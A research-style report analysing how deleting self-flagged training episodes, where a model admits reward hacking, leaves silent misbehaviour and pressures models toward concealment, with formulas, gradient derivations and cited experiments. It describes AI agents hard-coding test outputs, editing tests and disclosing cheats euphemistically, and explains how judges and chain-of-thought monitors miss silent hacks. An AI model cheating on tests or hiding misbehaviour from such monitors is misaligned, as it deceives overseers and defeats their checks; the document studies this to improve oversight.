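# Removing self-flagged episodes from training data as selection against disclosure

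## What self-flagged episodes are and why developers remove them

Developers train large language models partly on transcripts produced by other models or by earlier versions of the same model. Before training, they remove wrong answers, garbled text, and cases in which the model misbehaved, for instance by cheating on a test. Sometimes the most convenient evidence of misbehaviour is the model's own admission. A filter that relies on admissions removes only the misbehaviour that the model mentioned.

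An *episode* here means a complete transcript of a model working on a task, including its reasoning, actions, answer and any report it writes afterwards. A *disclosure* is a statement anywhere in the episode in which the model reveals its own misbehaviour. An episode is *self-flagged* if someone marks it as misbehaviour because of a disclosure. Misbehaviour is *silent* if the episode contains no disclosure of it. A *disclosure-based filter* removes episodes because they contain disclosures. An *independent detector* looks for misbehaviour using evidence other than the model's statements, such as hidden tests or logs of its actions.

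### One episode on its way to the training set

A coding agent is a language model that can read files and run commands. A developer might ask one to write a function and supply tests that the function must pass. After some failed attempts, the agent opens the test file, finds the expected output for every input, and writes code that returns those outputs instead of computing them. The taxonomy in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) classifies this behaviour as a form of *reward hacking*, which means earning the score without doing the task. It does not count reading the test file alone as hacking. The agent then adds a closing message saying that the function returns stored values for the listed cases and will fail on any others.

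The tests pass, so the automatic check gives the episode full marks. A second language model then reviews the transcript as a judge. It reads the closing message and rejects the episode, so the next training set does not include it.

If the agent instead writes the same code and ends with a note that all tests pass, the judge has to work out from the code alone that the function computes nothing. Any decent judge will manage this in a ten-line function but may well miss it in a change spread over thirty files. Both episodes contain the same misbehaviour, but the candid one is far more likely to be removed.

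Some labels do rest on an agent's own words. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) includes a case from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark with tests altered so that no valid solution can pass them. An agent that could not edit the test files created a new file inside the test directory. This was labeled reward hacking, and the stated reason was something the agent had written earlier: "Since I cannot modify tests, I need to create the missing migration file." The paper was studying oversight of agents, not cleaning a training set, and the benchmark supplied independent evidence, since any pass on an impossible test is suspect. Even so, when 30 runs of one model passed such tests, the verifier model confirmed only 20 as reward hacks. Ordinary tasks don't provide that independent evidence.

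### How episodes become training data

In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the developer gives the model finished episodes and adjusts its weights to make it more likely to produce the same text. Plain SFT treats every episode as an example to follow and has no way to mark one as bad, so the developer's main control is to leave bad episodes out.

The developer chooses the training set by *rejection sampling*, which means drawing several answers per prompt, keeping those that pass a check, and training on them. For coding agents, the check is typically whether the submitted patch passes the tests (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026, *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*).

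*Distillation* trains one model, the student, on episodes produced by another, the teacher. *Marathoner* (2026) ran the large model Kimi K3 on 53,000 tasks in three agent programs, kept the 40,820 successful episodes and fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on them. The student learns the teacher's habits only from the successful episodes.

In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program or a judge scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. The low score on a bad episode therefore trains the model away from what it did, a use that bad episodes don't have in SFT.

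In practice, developers combine these methods. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the sequence used for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1: SFT on heavily filtered reasoning samples, then RL, then rejection sampling from the RL model to build a new SFT set, then more RL. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the rejection-sampling stage produced about 600,000 reasoning samples, and DeepSeek also discarded reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. So there is precedent for filtering on the reasoning text as well as the answer, though DeepSeek did it for legibility.

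### Where the model discloses, and what the filter reads

A model can disclose in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before its answer. An admission there is unprompted and is usually a plan ("the tests only use five inputs, so I can return those"). A model can also disclose in the final answer, where the user will read it, or in a later report such as a *confession*, which a developer requests after the answer and rewards only for honesty. A filter can act only on the text it processes, so where a model discloses affects whether the filter removes the episode.

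The recipe for Beam, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from Reflection, shows how much this varies within a single project. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection trained two separate expert models, one for agentic work and one for alignment with human values. It trained each with a short SFT phase followed by RL, then merged the two by distillation.

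Rejection sampling supplied part of the SFT data. Reflection kept an episode generated from its tool-use tasks only if it earned full reward, passed the *trace graders* and fit within a 64,000-token context, and it kept at most three episodes per task. The trace graders were models and programmatic checks that assessed whether an episode was suitable to imitate. Among other things, they checked that reported facts were supported by tool outputs, that the reasoning was consistent with the action taken, and that the model had earned its reward by completing the task rather than taking a shortcut.

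These graders can see the reasoning, since they compare it with the actions. If the chain of thought announces a shortcut, that is direct evidence for the shortcut check. An agent that reasons about an honest implementation and then hard-codes the answers should fail the consistency check, whereas an agent that announces the hard-coding and carries it out is consistent. Reflection's criteria for these episodes don't list an admission as a ground for rejection, so it would be unfair to say the filter is designed to select on disclosure. A disclosure can still easily change the verdict, but only measurement could show whether it does so on balance.

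In the RL stage, a judge reviewed software and terminal attempts that had passed their tests. Reflection showed it only the final patch, so an admission in the chain of thought or closing message could not affect its verdict, but one in a code comment could. If the judge flagged a hack, the attempt lost its entire correctness score. Reflection monitored the chain of thought for signs of intended hacking but put no direct optimisation pressure on it. For office work such as reports and spreadsheets, which have no unit tests, it audited the agent's trajectory as well as the finished document and gave zero reward to the shortcuts it detected. It also removed whole tasks from the pool after observing new hacks on them. This removes attempts that did not admit the hack as well as those that did, however the hack was discovered.

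Other published filters rely more on the transcript. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) prints the prompt for a model that reviews episodes before SFT. The reviewer must read the entire conversation, including the reasoning, and may not consult private verifiers or anything else outside it. The prompt includes the sensible caution that reasoning is not itself evidence of execution. But if a hack leaves no clear trace in the commands and their output, such a reviewer can detect it only from what the agent wrote about it.

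The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a milder example, in which the fault is guessing rather than rigging a test. When Alibaba's Qwen team built its first set of reasoning samples, it removed responses that "clearly indicate guesswork without adequate reasoning", but it published no criterion for recognising guesswork. That description fits a response that says "I'll just guess" but not a confident, invented derivation. In part of Beam's data, Reflection applied nearly the reverse rule, removing episodes in which the model guessed *instead of* acknowledging that it did not know or lacked the necessary tool. The two rules have opposite effects on candour, but both look like routine quality control.

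### The argument

When two episodes contain the same hack and the model's output discloses it in only one, the filter deletes that episode and the next model trains on the other. The filter does this without giving the honest episode a lower score.

Confession schemes show why this is easy to overlook. In OpenAI's version, described in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the model writes a second output after its answer. A separate reward model scores that output only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the answer. OpenAI promises that "nothing the model says in its confession is held against it during training". *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward it earned by cheating.

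That promise covers only reward. Suppose the developer keeps it, finishes the training run, and then uses the confessions to filter the SFT data for the next model, removing every episode with a confessed hack. Confessing didn't reduce the model's reward, but it did determine whether the episode would help shape the successor.

Neither OpenAI text describes this kind of clean-up, so this is a warning about a possible use of confessions. It is not far-fetched, because OpenAI recommends confessions as a monitoring and diagnostic tool during training as well as in deployment. Barak and colleagues also want to be able to build confession training into all production RL environments, which would give a developer a very large set of transcripts that the model had already labelled.

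A paragraph in Schulz (2025), *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, makes a closely related argument about monitors that read the chain of thought. Even if developers never train against such a monitor, he writes, they create indirect pressure when they patch the problems it finds, let its results guide their training methods and architectures, or suppress outputs because of it. This creates "selection pressure favoring misaligned behaviors that evade detection". Schulz discusses patching and suppressed outputs, but not the deletion of transcripts from training data. Applying his point to data filters is a small extension, but filters make the same kind of selection automatically, over thousands of episodes at a time, whereas developers patch problems occasionally and after some thought.

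### Why developers delete these episodes anyway

Developers have sensible reasons to remove these episodes. An episode in which the agent hacked its way past the tests is a false success, and SFT would teach it as a real one. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), which presents a cybersecurity model, audited even successful coding runs because a run can pass when the agent has found a leaked fix or manipulated the evaluator, and can end in claims that the record of its actions does not support. Another concern is that shortcuts learned in training may spread, and OpenAI points to work by other groups in which they generalised to worse behaviour in deployment.

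Filtering can also improve performance. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports an experiment in which GLM-4.6 was fine-tuned on agent episodes with and without rejection sampling. Its average benchmark score was 0.405 before fine-tuning, 0.205 after training on the unfiltered episodes, and 0.421 after training on the filtered ones. Slinko and colleagues report a smaller benefit from discarding failed runs, a 2.4% improvement in the rate of resolved software issues. These filters removed failed or poor episodes in general, so the figures don't measure the gain from deleting hacks in particular, let alone admitted hacks. Not all developers filter from the start. For the *K2-Horizon* (2026) models, the developers ran the main phase of SFT on all episodes without checking correctness, then replayed the correct ones while lowering the learning rate.

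The best reason for using admissions specifically is that they are fairly good evidence and easy to check. Barak and colleagues point out that verifying one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for everything that might be wrong with it. OpenAI notes that in many real tasks the developer has no external label for whether the model complied. An admission may then be the only sign of trouble. If the developer knowingly leaves the episode in the SFT set unchanged, the next model learns to hack as well as to admit it, and the hacking is still a problem even when the model admits it.

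### Two claims that need separating

Critics of disclosure-based filters can mean two different things, and the evidence needed for them is very different.

One claim is about the data. After filtering, silent episodes make up a larger share of the remaining misbehaviour. This is true whenever the filter removes disclosed misbehaviour at a higher rate than silent misbehaviour, which a developer can check from the data without running an experiment on a model. If the filter removes every disclosed episode and no silent ones, all the remaining misbehaviour is silent. The share grows because there are fewer disclosed episodes, since deletion alone doesn't increase the number of silent ones.

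The other claim is that a model trained on the filtered data misbehaves silently more often than it would have otherwise. This does not follow from the claim about the data, because the filter also reduces the total amount of misbehaviour in the training set. If ten episodes in a hundred contain a hack and the model discloses six of them, the next model is trained on four hacks instead of ten, and it may well hack less as a result, silently or otherwise. It may also have learned to disclose from another part of its training. But every hack left in the data comes without an admission, and SFT teaches by imitation. Which effect is larger depends on the model, the training method and the amount of data, so the question has to be settled by experiment.

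The *misbehaviour rate*, *m*, is the share of episodes in which the model misbehaves, and the *disclosure rate*, *d*, is the share of those misbehaving episodes in which it discloses the misbehaviour. A filter can lower both, in which case silent misbehaviour may become rarer or more common, depending on how far each fell. A developer's report that the new model hacks less and a critic's report that it confesses less can both be true, since the first is about *m* and the second is about *d*. Assessing the filter's effect on the model requires measuring both rates with an independent detector, because a count based on the model's own admissions would miss the episodes it didn't disclose.

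## What a disclosure-based filter leaves in the data

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 10,000 episodes and the model misbehaves in 1,000 of them, so *m* is 10%. It discloses what it did in 800 of those 1,000, so *d* is 80%, and says nothing about it in the other 200. Assume for now that the filter finds every disclosure and that no honest episode contains one.

The filter deletes the 800 disclosed cases and leaves 9,200 episodes, of which 9,000 are honest and 200 are silent hacks. The misbehaviour rate falls from 10% to 2.2%. All the remaining misbehaviour is silent, so the disclosure rate falls from 80% to zero.

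In symbols, disclosed misbehaviour makes up *md* of the data and silent misbehaviour makes up *m*(1 − *d*). Deleting the disclosed part leaves 1 − *md* of the original set, which gives:

misbehaviour rate after filtering = *m*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *md*)

Here that is 0.02 / 0.92, or 2.2%. The disclosure rate after filtering is zero whatever *m* and *d* were, as long as some silent misbehaviour remains. (If *d* were 100%, no misbehaviour would be left to take a rate of.)

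How well the filter cleans the data depends on how many of its hacks the model disclosed. If it had disclosed only 200 of the 1,000, the filter would leave 800 hacks among 9,800 episodes, a misbehaviour rate of 8.2%.

### What each figure supports

Filtering raises the share of silent hacks in the data from 2.0% to 2.2%. All 200 silent hacks remain, but the dataset is smaller, so their share grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − *md*), about 1.09.

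The fall in disclosure from 80% to zero establishes the claim about the data, because silent episodes used to make up a fifth of the misbehaviour and now make up all of what remains. These numbers give much less support to the claim about the model. A model that exactly reproduced the frequencies in the filtered data would hack silently in 2.2% of episodes instead of 2.0%, and would hack less than a quarter as often overall. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* raises much the same concern as Schulz, that selecting against observed reward hacking may favour misbehaviour that escapes notice, but counting episodes cannot test that concern.

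In one robotics experiment, retraining made undetected failures of one type rarer, but the failures that still occurred were more likely to go undetected. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) retrained a robot's control policy on runs that a simulator had confirmed as successes, while a separate monitor judged each run from images. The monitor wrongly accepted a type of failure called a hover in 5.0% of the baseline policy's runs and in 0.9% of runs after retraining. However, it accepted 31.1% of the hovers that occurred under the baseline policy and 50.0% of those that occurred after retraining.

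There is still reason to care about what kind of misbehaviour remains. *AuditBench* (2026) describes models that researchers deliberately trained to have a behaviour and hide it. For one version, they took conversations designed to extract a confession, rewrote replies to remove any confession, and added 1,000 transcripts that showed the behaviour. A disclosure-based filter unintentionally leaves a similar but milder mixture, because the remaining episodes of misbehaviour lack an admission but don't show the model evading questions.

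### When misbehaviour is common

In the example, the silent share of the data barely changes because *md* is only 8%, but it can change a great deal where hacking is common. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave coding agents 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. They counted an episode as cheating if the agent edited the test file or if its code passed the contradicting test, so the count did not depend on what the agent wrote about itself. Two language models then judged whether the agent's final report disclosed the problem.

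OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of its 120 episodes, and both judges found at least partial disclosure in 63 of those 103. Deleting the 63 would leave 57 episodes, including 40 cheating episodes in which the judges did not both find disclosure. Those 40 episodes would go from 33% of the data to 70%.

These tasks were built to provoke cheating, so the rates in ordinary data should be lower. But real test suites do contain mistakes, and rejection sampling makes the problem worse. If a developer keeps only the episodes that pass every test, then on tasks like these every surviving episode is a cheat. With *m* at 100%, the formula also gives a misbehaviour rate of 100% after disclosure filtering, because the filter removes the cheats that the agent explained and leaves the rest.

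Pooling episodes from several teachers adds a further distortion because disclosure rates vary widely between models. Five of the seven models that Ozer and Nti tested cheated, in 467 episodes. Kimi K3 at least partly disclosed all 83 of its cheats, while Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in 17 of 120. Gemini produced about a quarter of the cheating episodes. If a filter removed every episode with at least partial disclosure, Gemini would account for half of the 208 that remained, and Kimi for none. A student trained on the filtered pool would therefore learn about cheating mainly from the teacher that disclosed it least often.

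### Filters that miss some disclosures

Real filters overlook some admissions. If the filter removes a share *r* of the disclosed episodes, then *d*(1 − *r*) of the original misbehaviour survives with its disclosure and 1 − *d* survives in silence, so:

disclosure rate after filtering = *d*(1 − *r*) / (*d*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *d*)

The misbehaviour rate becomes *m*(1 − *rd*) / (1 − *rmd*). For the 10,000 episodes this gives:

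| Disclosed episodes deleted (*r*) | Episodes left | Disclosed hacks left | Silent hacks left | Misbehaviour rate | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 800 | 200 | 10.0% | 80% |
| 50% | 9,600 | 400 | 200 | 6.3% | 67% |
| 75% | 9,400 | 200 | 200 | 4.3% | 50% |
| 90% | 9,280 | 80 | 200 | 3.0% | 29% |
| 100% | 9,200 | 0 | 200 | 2.2% | 0% |

The data start with four disclosed hacks for every silent one, and a filter that removes a fraction *r* of the disclosed hacks multiplies that ratio by 1 − *r*. Removing half of them changes the ratio from 4:1 to 2:1, which lowers the disclosure rate from 80% to 67%. The rate falls slowly at first and then steeply as *r* approaches 1, so making a leaky filter more thorough lowers the rate more per deleted hack than introducing the leaky filter did.

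The formula treats the deleted disclosures as a random sample of all disclosures, which they rarely are. Ozer and Nti had planned to measure disclosure with a keyword search. The search found 95 reports, while their judges found 259 that at least partly disclosed the conflict. If all 95 were among the 259, *r* was 37%, and a filter using those keywords would lower the disclosure rate among the cheating episodes from 55% to 44%.

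The disclosures that such a filter misses matter more than the 11 points. Many partial disclosures used neutral phrases such as "compatibility value" for the special case and left out that it breaks the specification. The judges counted 142 reports that explained the conflict clearly. If the keywords caught only reports of that kind, clear explanations would drop from 30% of the cheating episodes to 13%, and most of the remaining disclosures would be euphemisms.

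Admissions in the reasoning text have the same weakness. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), 72% of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit rationale, close to the 80% assumed here. But a typical rationale presents the exploit as ordinary efficiency. One agent reasoned that changing the number of iterations would improve its reported speedup and would be simpler than rewriting the algorithm. A judge looking for intent to cheat could easily miss such a rationale.

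### Why the two rates fall together

In every row of the table, lower misbehaviour comes with lower disclosure. No choice of threshold or wording avoids this if the rule applies to each episode separately and depends only on whether there is an admission.

The proof allows the rule to involve chance. The rule keeps an episode with probability *p* if it contains an admission and with probability *q* if it doesn't, where *q* is above zero. Silent hacks and honest episodes both lack an admission, so both survive at rate *q*. The ratio *k* = *p*/*q* is the survival rate of admitted hacks relative to all other episodes.

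Before filtering, there are *m* / (1 − *m*) misbehaving episodes for each honest one and *d* / (1 − *d*) disclosed hacks for each silent one. Filtering multiplies the first ratio by *dk* + 1 − *d* and the second by *k*.

If *d* is strictly between 0 and 1, *dk* + 1 − *d* is below 1 exactly when *k* is below 1. So the rule can lower the misbehaviour rate only by keeping admitted hacks less often than other episodes, which also lowers the disclosure rate. With random deletion, this result holds for expected numbers, but a small dataset can deviate by chance.

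The proof assumes that the rule judges each episode separately and cannot tell a silent hack from honest work. It therefore doesn't cover a rule that also uses an independent detector, or one that discards all the samples from a prompt together. Replacing each deleted episode with a new sample also changes the arithmetic, because the replacements include silent hacks too.

### Honest episodes that contain an admission

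So far no honest episode has contained an admission, but in practice models sometimes confess to things they did not do. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned models about behaviours that nobody had trained them to have. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, confessed to four of these behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. Some of Llama's confessions may have been true, since one of the four behaviours was inventing citations, which a model can do without special training.

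If 2.5% of honest episodes contain an admission, the filter in the example would discard 225 of them along with the 800 hacks. At 20% it would discard 1,800, more than two honest episodes for each hack. These rates only indicate a range, because they come from models answering direct questions rather than volunteering admissions. Training can also lower the rate. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 examples in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was correct. When later asked about hidden objectives, the model falsely claimed one in no more than 1% of cases.

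The filter can also wrongly flag an episode that contains no admission. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), a Llama model that read the chain of thought for signs of hacking wrongly flagged 53.1% of ordinary mathematical reasoning. The rate fell to 13.4% when a revised prompt told the monitor to flag a response only on clear positive evidence in the reasoning, such as an explicit mention of exploiting the verifier. This correction is sensible, but it also makes the monitor depend more on admissions. A developer who tunes a filter only to reduce false alarms may therefore unintentionally make it disclosure-based.

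The proof also depends on how common false admissions are. If honest episodes can contain admissions, filtering multiplies the ratio of misbehaving to honest episodes by (*dk* + 1 − *d*) / (*fk* + 1 − *f*). For *k* below 1, this factor is less than 1 only if *d* exceeds *f*. If admissions are more common in honest episodes than in misbehaving ones, deleting the episodes that contain them raises the misbehaviour rate.

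In Ozer and Nti's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 episodes, and in 238 of them they reported the contradicting test to the user. A crude filter that removes any report mentioning the conflict would delete those 238. Gemini cheated in all 120 of its episodes, so misbehaviour makes up a third of the combined data before filtering. If the filter also removed the 17 Gemini reports with at least partial disclosure, it would leave 105 episodes, of which 103 would be cheats.

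### Temptation resisted

An agent might note in its reasoning that it could return the stored answers, decide against it because the user wants a working function, and implement the function properly. A filter that looks for talk of cheating will delete this episode, although it shows the behaviour the developer wants.

Checking the announced plan against the actions would keep an episode in the data if the model never carried out the plan. This check is needed because statements of intent don't reliably show what a model did. Li and colleagues gave their models a hidden objective, and the models admitted to having it whether or not they had carried it out. Completion rates ranged from 45% to 100% across tasks.

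Suppose 300 of the 9,000 honest episodes in the example report a temptation resisted and another 100 contain a false admission. The filter now deletes 1,200 episodes, a third of them honest, and leaves 8,800. The 200 silent hacks make up 2.3% of the remaining data, compared with 2.2% when the filter deletes only the 800 disclosed hacks. A developer who tracks only the misbehaviour rate will hardly notice the change. But the data now contain no episode in which the model talks about its own misconduct, whether it committed, resisted or only imagined it.

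*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) provides some evidence of how useful such episodes are for training. Researchers at Anthropic fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant had an unethical way to reach its goal and did not take it. This lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour on similar test scenarios only from 22% to 15%. They then generated transcripts under extra instructions that made the assistant more likely to reason openly about its ethics and values instead of ignoring the unethical option. The best of these datasets lowered the rate to about 3%, and the results were similar when all the datasets were cut to the same size. The open reasoning appeared in the explanation to the user, because the transcripts had no separate chain of thought. The gap between 15% and 3% suggests that the honest episodes most at risk of deletion are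 more useful than the average honest episode, but it does not directly measure the loss from this filter, because the assistant was reasoning about values and not necessarily admitting temptation.

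## How deletion changes the model in fine-tuning, rejection sampling and distillation

When a model trains on its own episodes, deleting some of them initially has the same effect as punishing them. Training on the remaining episodes penalizes the deleted ones, even though the developer never assigns a penalty. The equivalence is exact only for the first training step. Later effects depend on how the developer collects the episodes and how long training lasts.

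### Deletion as a penalty

Write *p*(*y*) for the probability that the model produces episode *y* in response to a given prompt. SFT raises log *p*(*y*) for each training episode by moving the weights along its gradient, ∇ log *p*(*y*), which is the direction in which that log-probability rises fastest. Let E stand for the average over episodes sampled from the model itself. The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives:

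∇ log *p*(*y*) = ∇*p*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)

To take the average, multiply by *p*(*y*) and sum over all possible episodes. The *p*(*y*) cancels:

E[∇ log *p*(*y*)] = Σ *p*(*y*) · ∇*p*(*y*) / *p*(*y*) = Σ ∇*p*(*y*) = ∇ Σ *p*(*y*) = ∇1 = 0

The last step works because probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. So when a model trains on all its own samples, the average update is zero. Each kind of episode moves the weights towards producing more of that kind, in proportion to how often it already occurs, and these changes cancel out.

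Now let kept(*y*) be 1 if the filter keeps the episode and 0 if it doesn't, and let deleted(*y*) be 1 − kept(*y*). Then:

E[kept(*y*) ∇ log *p*(*y*)] = E[∇ log *p*(*y*)] − E[deleted(*y*) ∇ log *p*(*y*)] = E[−deleted(*y*) ∇ log *p*(*y*)]

The expression on the right is the *policy gradient*, the basic update in RL, for a reward of −1 on every deleted episode and 0 on every other. If the developer also applies other checks, such as tests for correctness, the disclosure rule itself contributes a reward of −1 on the episodes it deletes that passed every other check.

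RL researchers know this result in another form. They often subtract a constant, the *baseline*, from every reward to reduce noise. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) explains that the baseline may also vary from sample to sample, as long as it is independent, given the prompt, of the answer it applies to. Subtracting a baseline of −1 turns rewards of −1 and 0 into 0 and 1, so the episodes that had a reward of −1 drop out of the gradient, as they do under deletion. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues reach the same conclusion for rewards of −1 and 1 in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025). Russo proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) that the gradient on accepted samples equals the policy gradient divided by the acceptance rate, because SFT averages over only the surviving episodes. In the example with 10,000 episodes, the filter accepts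 92%, so the step is about 9% longer.

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that a method that deletes every sample without a positive reward and trains on the others was competitive with two standard RL algorithms on reasoning tasks. If such a method also deleted self-flagged episodes, this could have a considerable effect on the model.

### Where the equivalence ends

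The derivation holds only for the first step on each batch, because it requires episodes sampled from the current weights. Russo shows that the later steps are ordinary supervised steps towards a fixed target, the old model's behaviour restricted to accepted episodes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, describe training with several steps per batch in the same way. For a simplified setting, they also prove that such training eventually finds the best action, assuming there is only one. The proof doesn't apply to a disclosure-based filter, because it gives honest work and silent hacks the same reward.

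A real penalty has a different effect from deletion once training has changed the weights. Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems with a reward of −1 for wrong answers. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, because training can lower the probability of a punished answer without limit. Deleting the wrong answers and training only on the correct ones was stable. In their analysis, deletion combines the penalty with a pull back towards the model that produced the samples, and this pull limits the damage. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that training only on correct answers made the model's output less diverse, while training only against wrong answers moved probability to alternatives that the model was already more likely to produce.

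Details of the pipeline can break the equality even at the first step. If the developer samples at a low temperature or excludes unlikely tokens, the episodes no longer come from *p*. In any finite batch, the gradients cancel only approximately, and repeated passes over the batch train the model towards the particular episodes in it. The SFT objective in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) divides each episode's log-probability by its length, so even unfiltered training on a model's own samples pushes the model towards shorter episodes. Deletion still acts as a penalty under this objective, but a flagged episode of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the weight of one with 1,000.

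### Does the gradient suppress the act or the admission?

A penalty on admitted hacks can teach the model to hack less or to admit less. A toy calculation helps show which effect is larger. It is illustrative, original to this report, and makes strong assumptions. It assumes a single prompt and a filter that catches every disclosure and nothing else. One *logit*, a score that the model converts into a probability, sets the misbehaviour rate *m*, and another sets the disclosure rate *d*. The two logits share no weights, and training moves both equally easily.

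The expected reward is −*md*. When a logit changes slightly, its probability *q* changes at the rate *q*(1 − *q*), so the first step pushes the logits as follows:

push on the act = −*d* · *m*(1 − *m*)

push on disclosure = −*m* · *d*(1 − *d*)

The ratio of the push on the act to the push on disclosure is (1 − *m*) / (1 − *d*). With *m* at 10% and *d* at 80%, as in the running example, the ratio is 4.5. If *m* is 90% and *d* stays the same, the ratio is 0.5, and the gradient acts mainly on disclosure.

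A push on disclosure doesn't necessarily make silent misbehaviour more common, because the push on the act reduces misbehaviour of both kinds. Silent misbehaviour makes up *m*(1 − *d*) of the episodes. Apart from the learning rate, the two pushes change that share by these amounts:

decrease through the act = *m*²*d*(1 − *d*) · (1 − *m*)²

increase through disclosure = *m*²*d*(1 − *d*) · *d*(1 − *d*)

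So silent misbehaviour rises only if *d*(1 − *d*) exceeds (1 − *m*)². At *d* = 80%, the left side is 0.16, so *m* has to be above 60%. Since *d*(1 − *d*) is at most 0.25, the first step always lowers silent misbehaviour if the model misbehaves less than half the time on that prompt.

This is reassuring for ordinary data, but it assumes that both logits move equally easily, which is doubtful. If training moves the disclosure logit *λ* times as easily, the condition becomes *λd*(1 − *d*) > (1 − *m*)², and in the running example silent misbehaviour rises once *λ* exceeds about 5.1. That could happen if each task has its own hack but a single habit of disclosure covers all of them. Training on each task would then shift the same habit, and six such tasks would be enough. If instead the model has one general tendency to cheat and words its admissions differently for each task, training would shift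 the cheating more than the disclosure. The algebra doesn't show which description fits a real language model better.

The first step can also be a misleading guide to where training ends up. When the toy model trains in many small steps on the filtered data from the running example, silent misbehaviour first falls from 2.0% to about 1.1%, because the act becomes rarer before disclosure has changed much. It then climbs to 2.2% as the disclosure rate approaches zero, because the model imitates the silent hacks still in the data. A developer who tests after a light fine-tune might therefore find less silent misbehaviour than after a longer one on the same data.

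Russo gives a more general result about the end of training when a filter's criterion is only a proxy for the developer's real goal. A model that fits the filtered data exactly does better on the real goal if the proxy and the goal are positively correlated across the old model's choices, and worse if they are negatively correlated. If a whole episode counts as one choice, "contains no disclosure" correlates positively with "contains no misbehaviour", so misbehaviour as a whole falls. It correlates negatively with "contains no silent misbehaviour", because the same misbehaviour can't be both disclosed and silent, so silent misbehaviour rises. In the running example this negative correlation is a negligible −0.04, but at *m* = 90% it is −0.75.

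### Refilling the deleted places

Developers often want a fixed number of episodes per prompt, so they sample again whenever the filter deletes one. On a prompt where *m* is 90% and *d* is 80%, perhaps because its tests contain an error, 72 of every 100 episodes are disclosed hacks, 18 are silent hacks and 10 are clean. The filter deletes the disclosed hacks and accepts the other 28 episodes. If the developer keeps sampling until 100 episodes have passed, the number of silent hacks rises from 18 to about 64, and the number of clean episodes from 10 to about 36.

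Without refill, the accepted episodes on this prompt have the same mixture, but there are only 28 of them. Refilling therefore gives more influence to prompts where the filter deletes many episodes. The effect on a whole dataset depends on how the misbehaviour is spread across prompts. Suppose the 1,000 hacks in the running example all come from 1,111 episodes on prompts like this one. Replacing the 800 deleted episodes raises the number of silent hacks from 200 to about 714, or 7.1% of the data. If every prompt had an *m* of 10%, refilling would raise it to only about 217. The overall misbehaviour and disclosure rates are the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell from them how much harm refilling will do.

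Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive how refilling changes the gradient. Plain deletion follows the gradient of the acceptance probability, while refilling, which samples until a set number of answers pass, follows the gradient of that probability's logarithm. This divides each prompt's gradient by its acceptance rate, so a prompt with 28% acceptance gets 3.6 times its former weight and one with 92% gets 1.09 times. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the logarithm or any other such rescaling. A disclosure-based filter gives a reason to avoid it, because the extra weight goes to prompts where admitted hacks are common, and the toy model predicts more silent misbehaviour where *m* is high.

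A developer can get much the same effect without deliberately refilling. Davis and Recht show that drawing a fixed number of answers per prompt and averaging over the accepted ones has nearly the same objective, and the match improves with more answers. A cap on episodes per task, like the limit of three that Reflection used for Beam, also stops the easy tasks from outnumbering the others. It's often hard to find out which variant a developer used. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes rejection sampling as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in its field.

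### Measuring the pressure

The acceptance rate *a* gives a simple measure of how far the filter tries to move the model. An accepted episode has probability *p*(*y*) in the original model and *p*(*y*)/*a* in the filtered distribution, because the accepted episodes have to add up to 1 again. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from one distribution to another is the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Here the ratio is 1/*a* for every accepted episode, so the divergence is simply:

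pressure = −ln *a* = −ln(1 − *md*)

The pressure is measured in *nats*, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A model that never produced a flagged episode would be at least this far from the original, and the filtered distribution is the closest that meets this condition. The pressure is −ln 0.92, or 0.08 nats, in the running example and 1.27 nats on the prompt with 28% acceptance.

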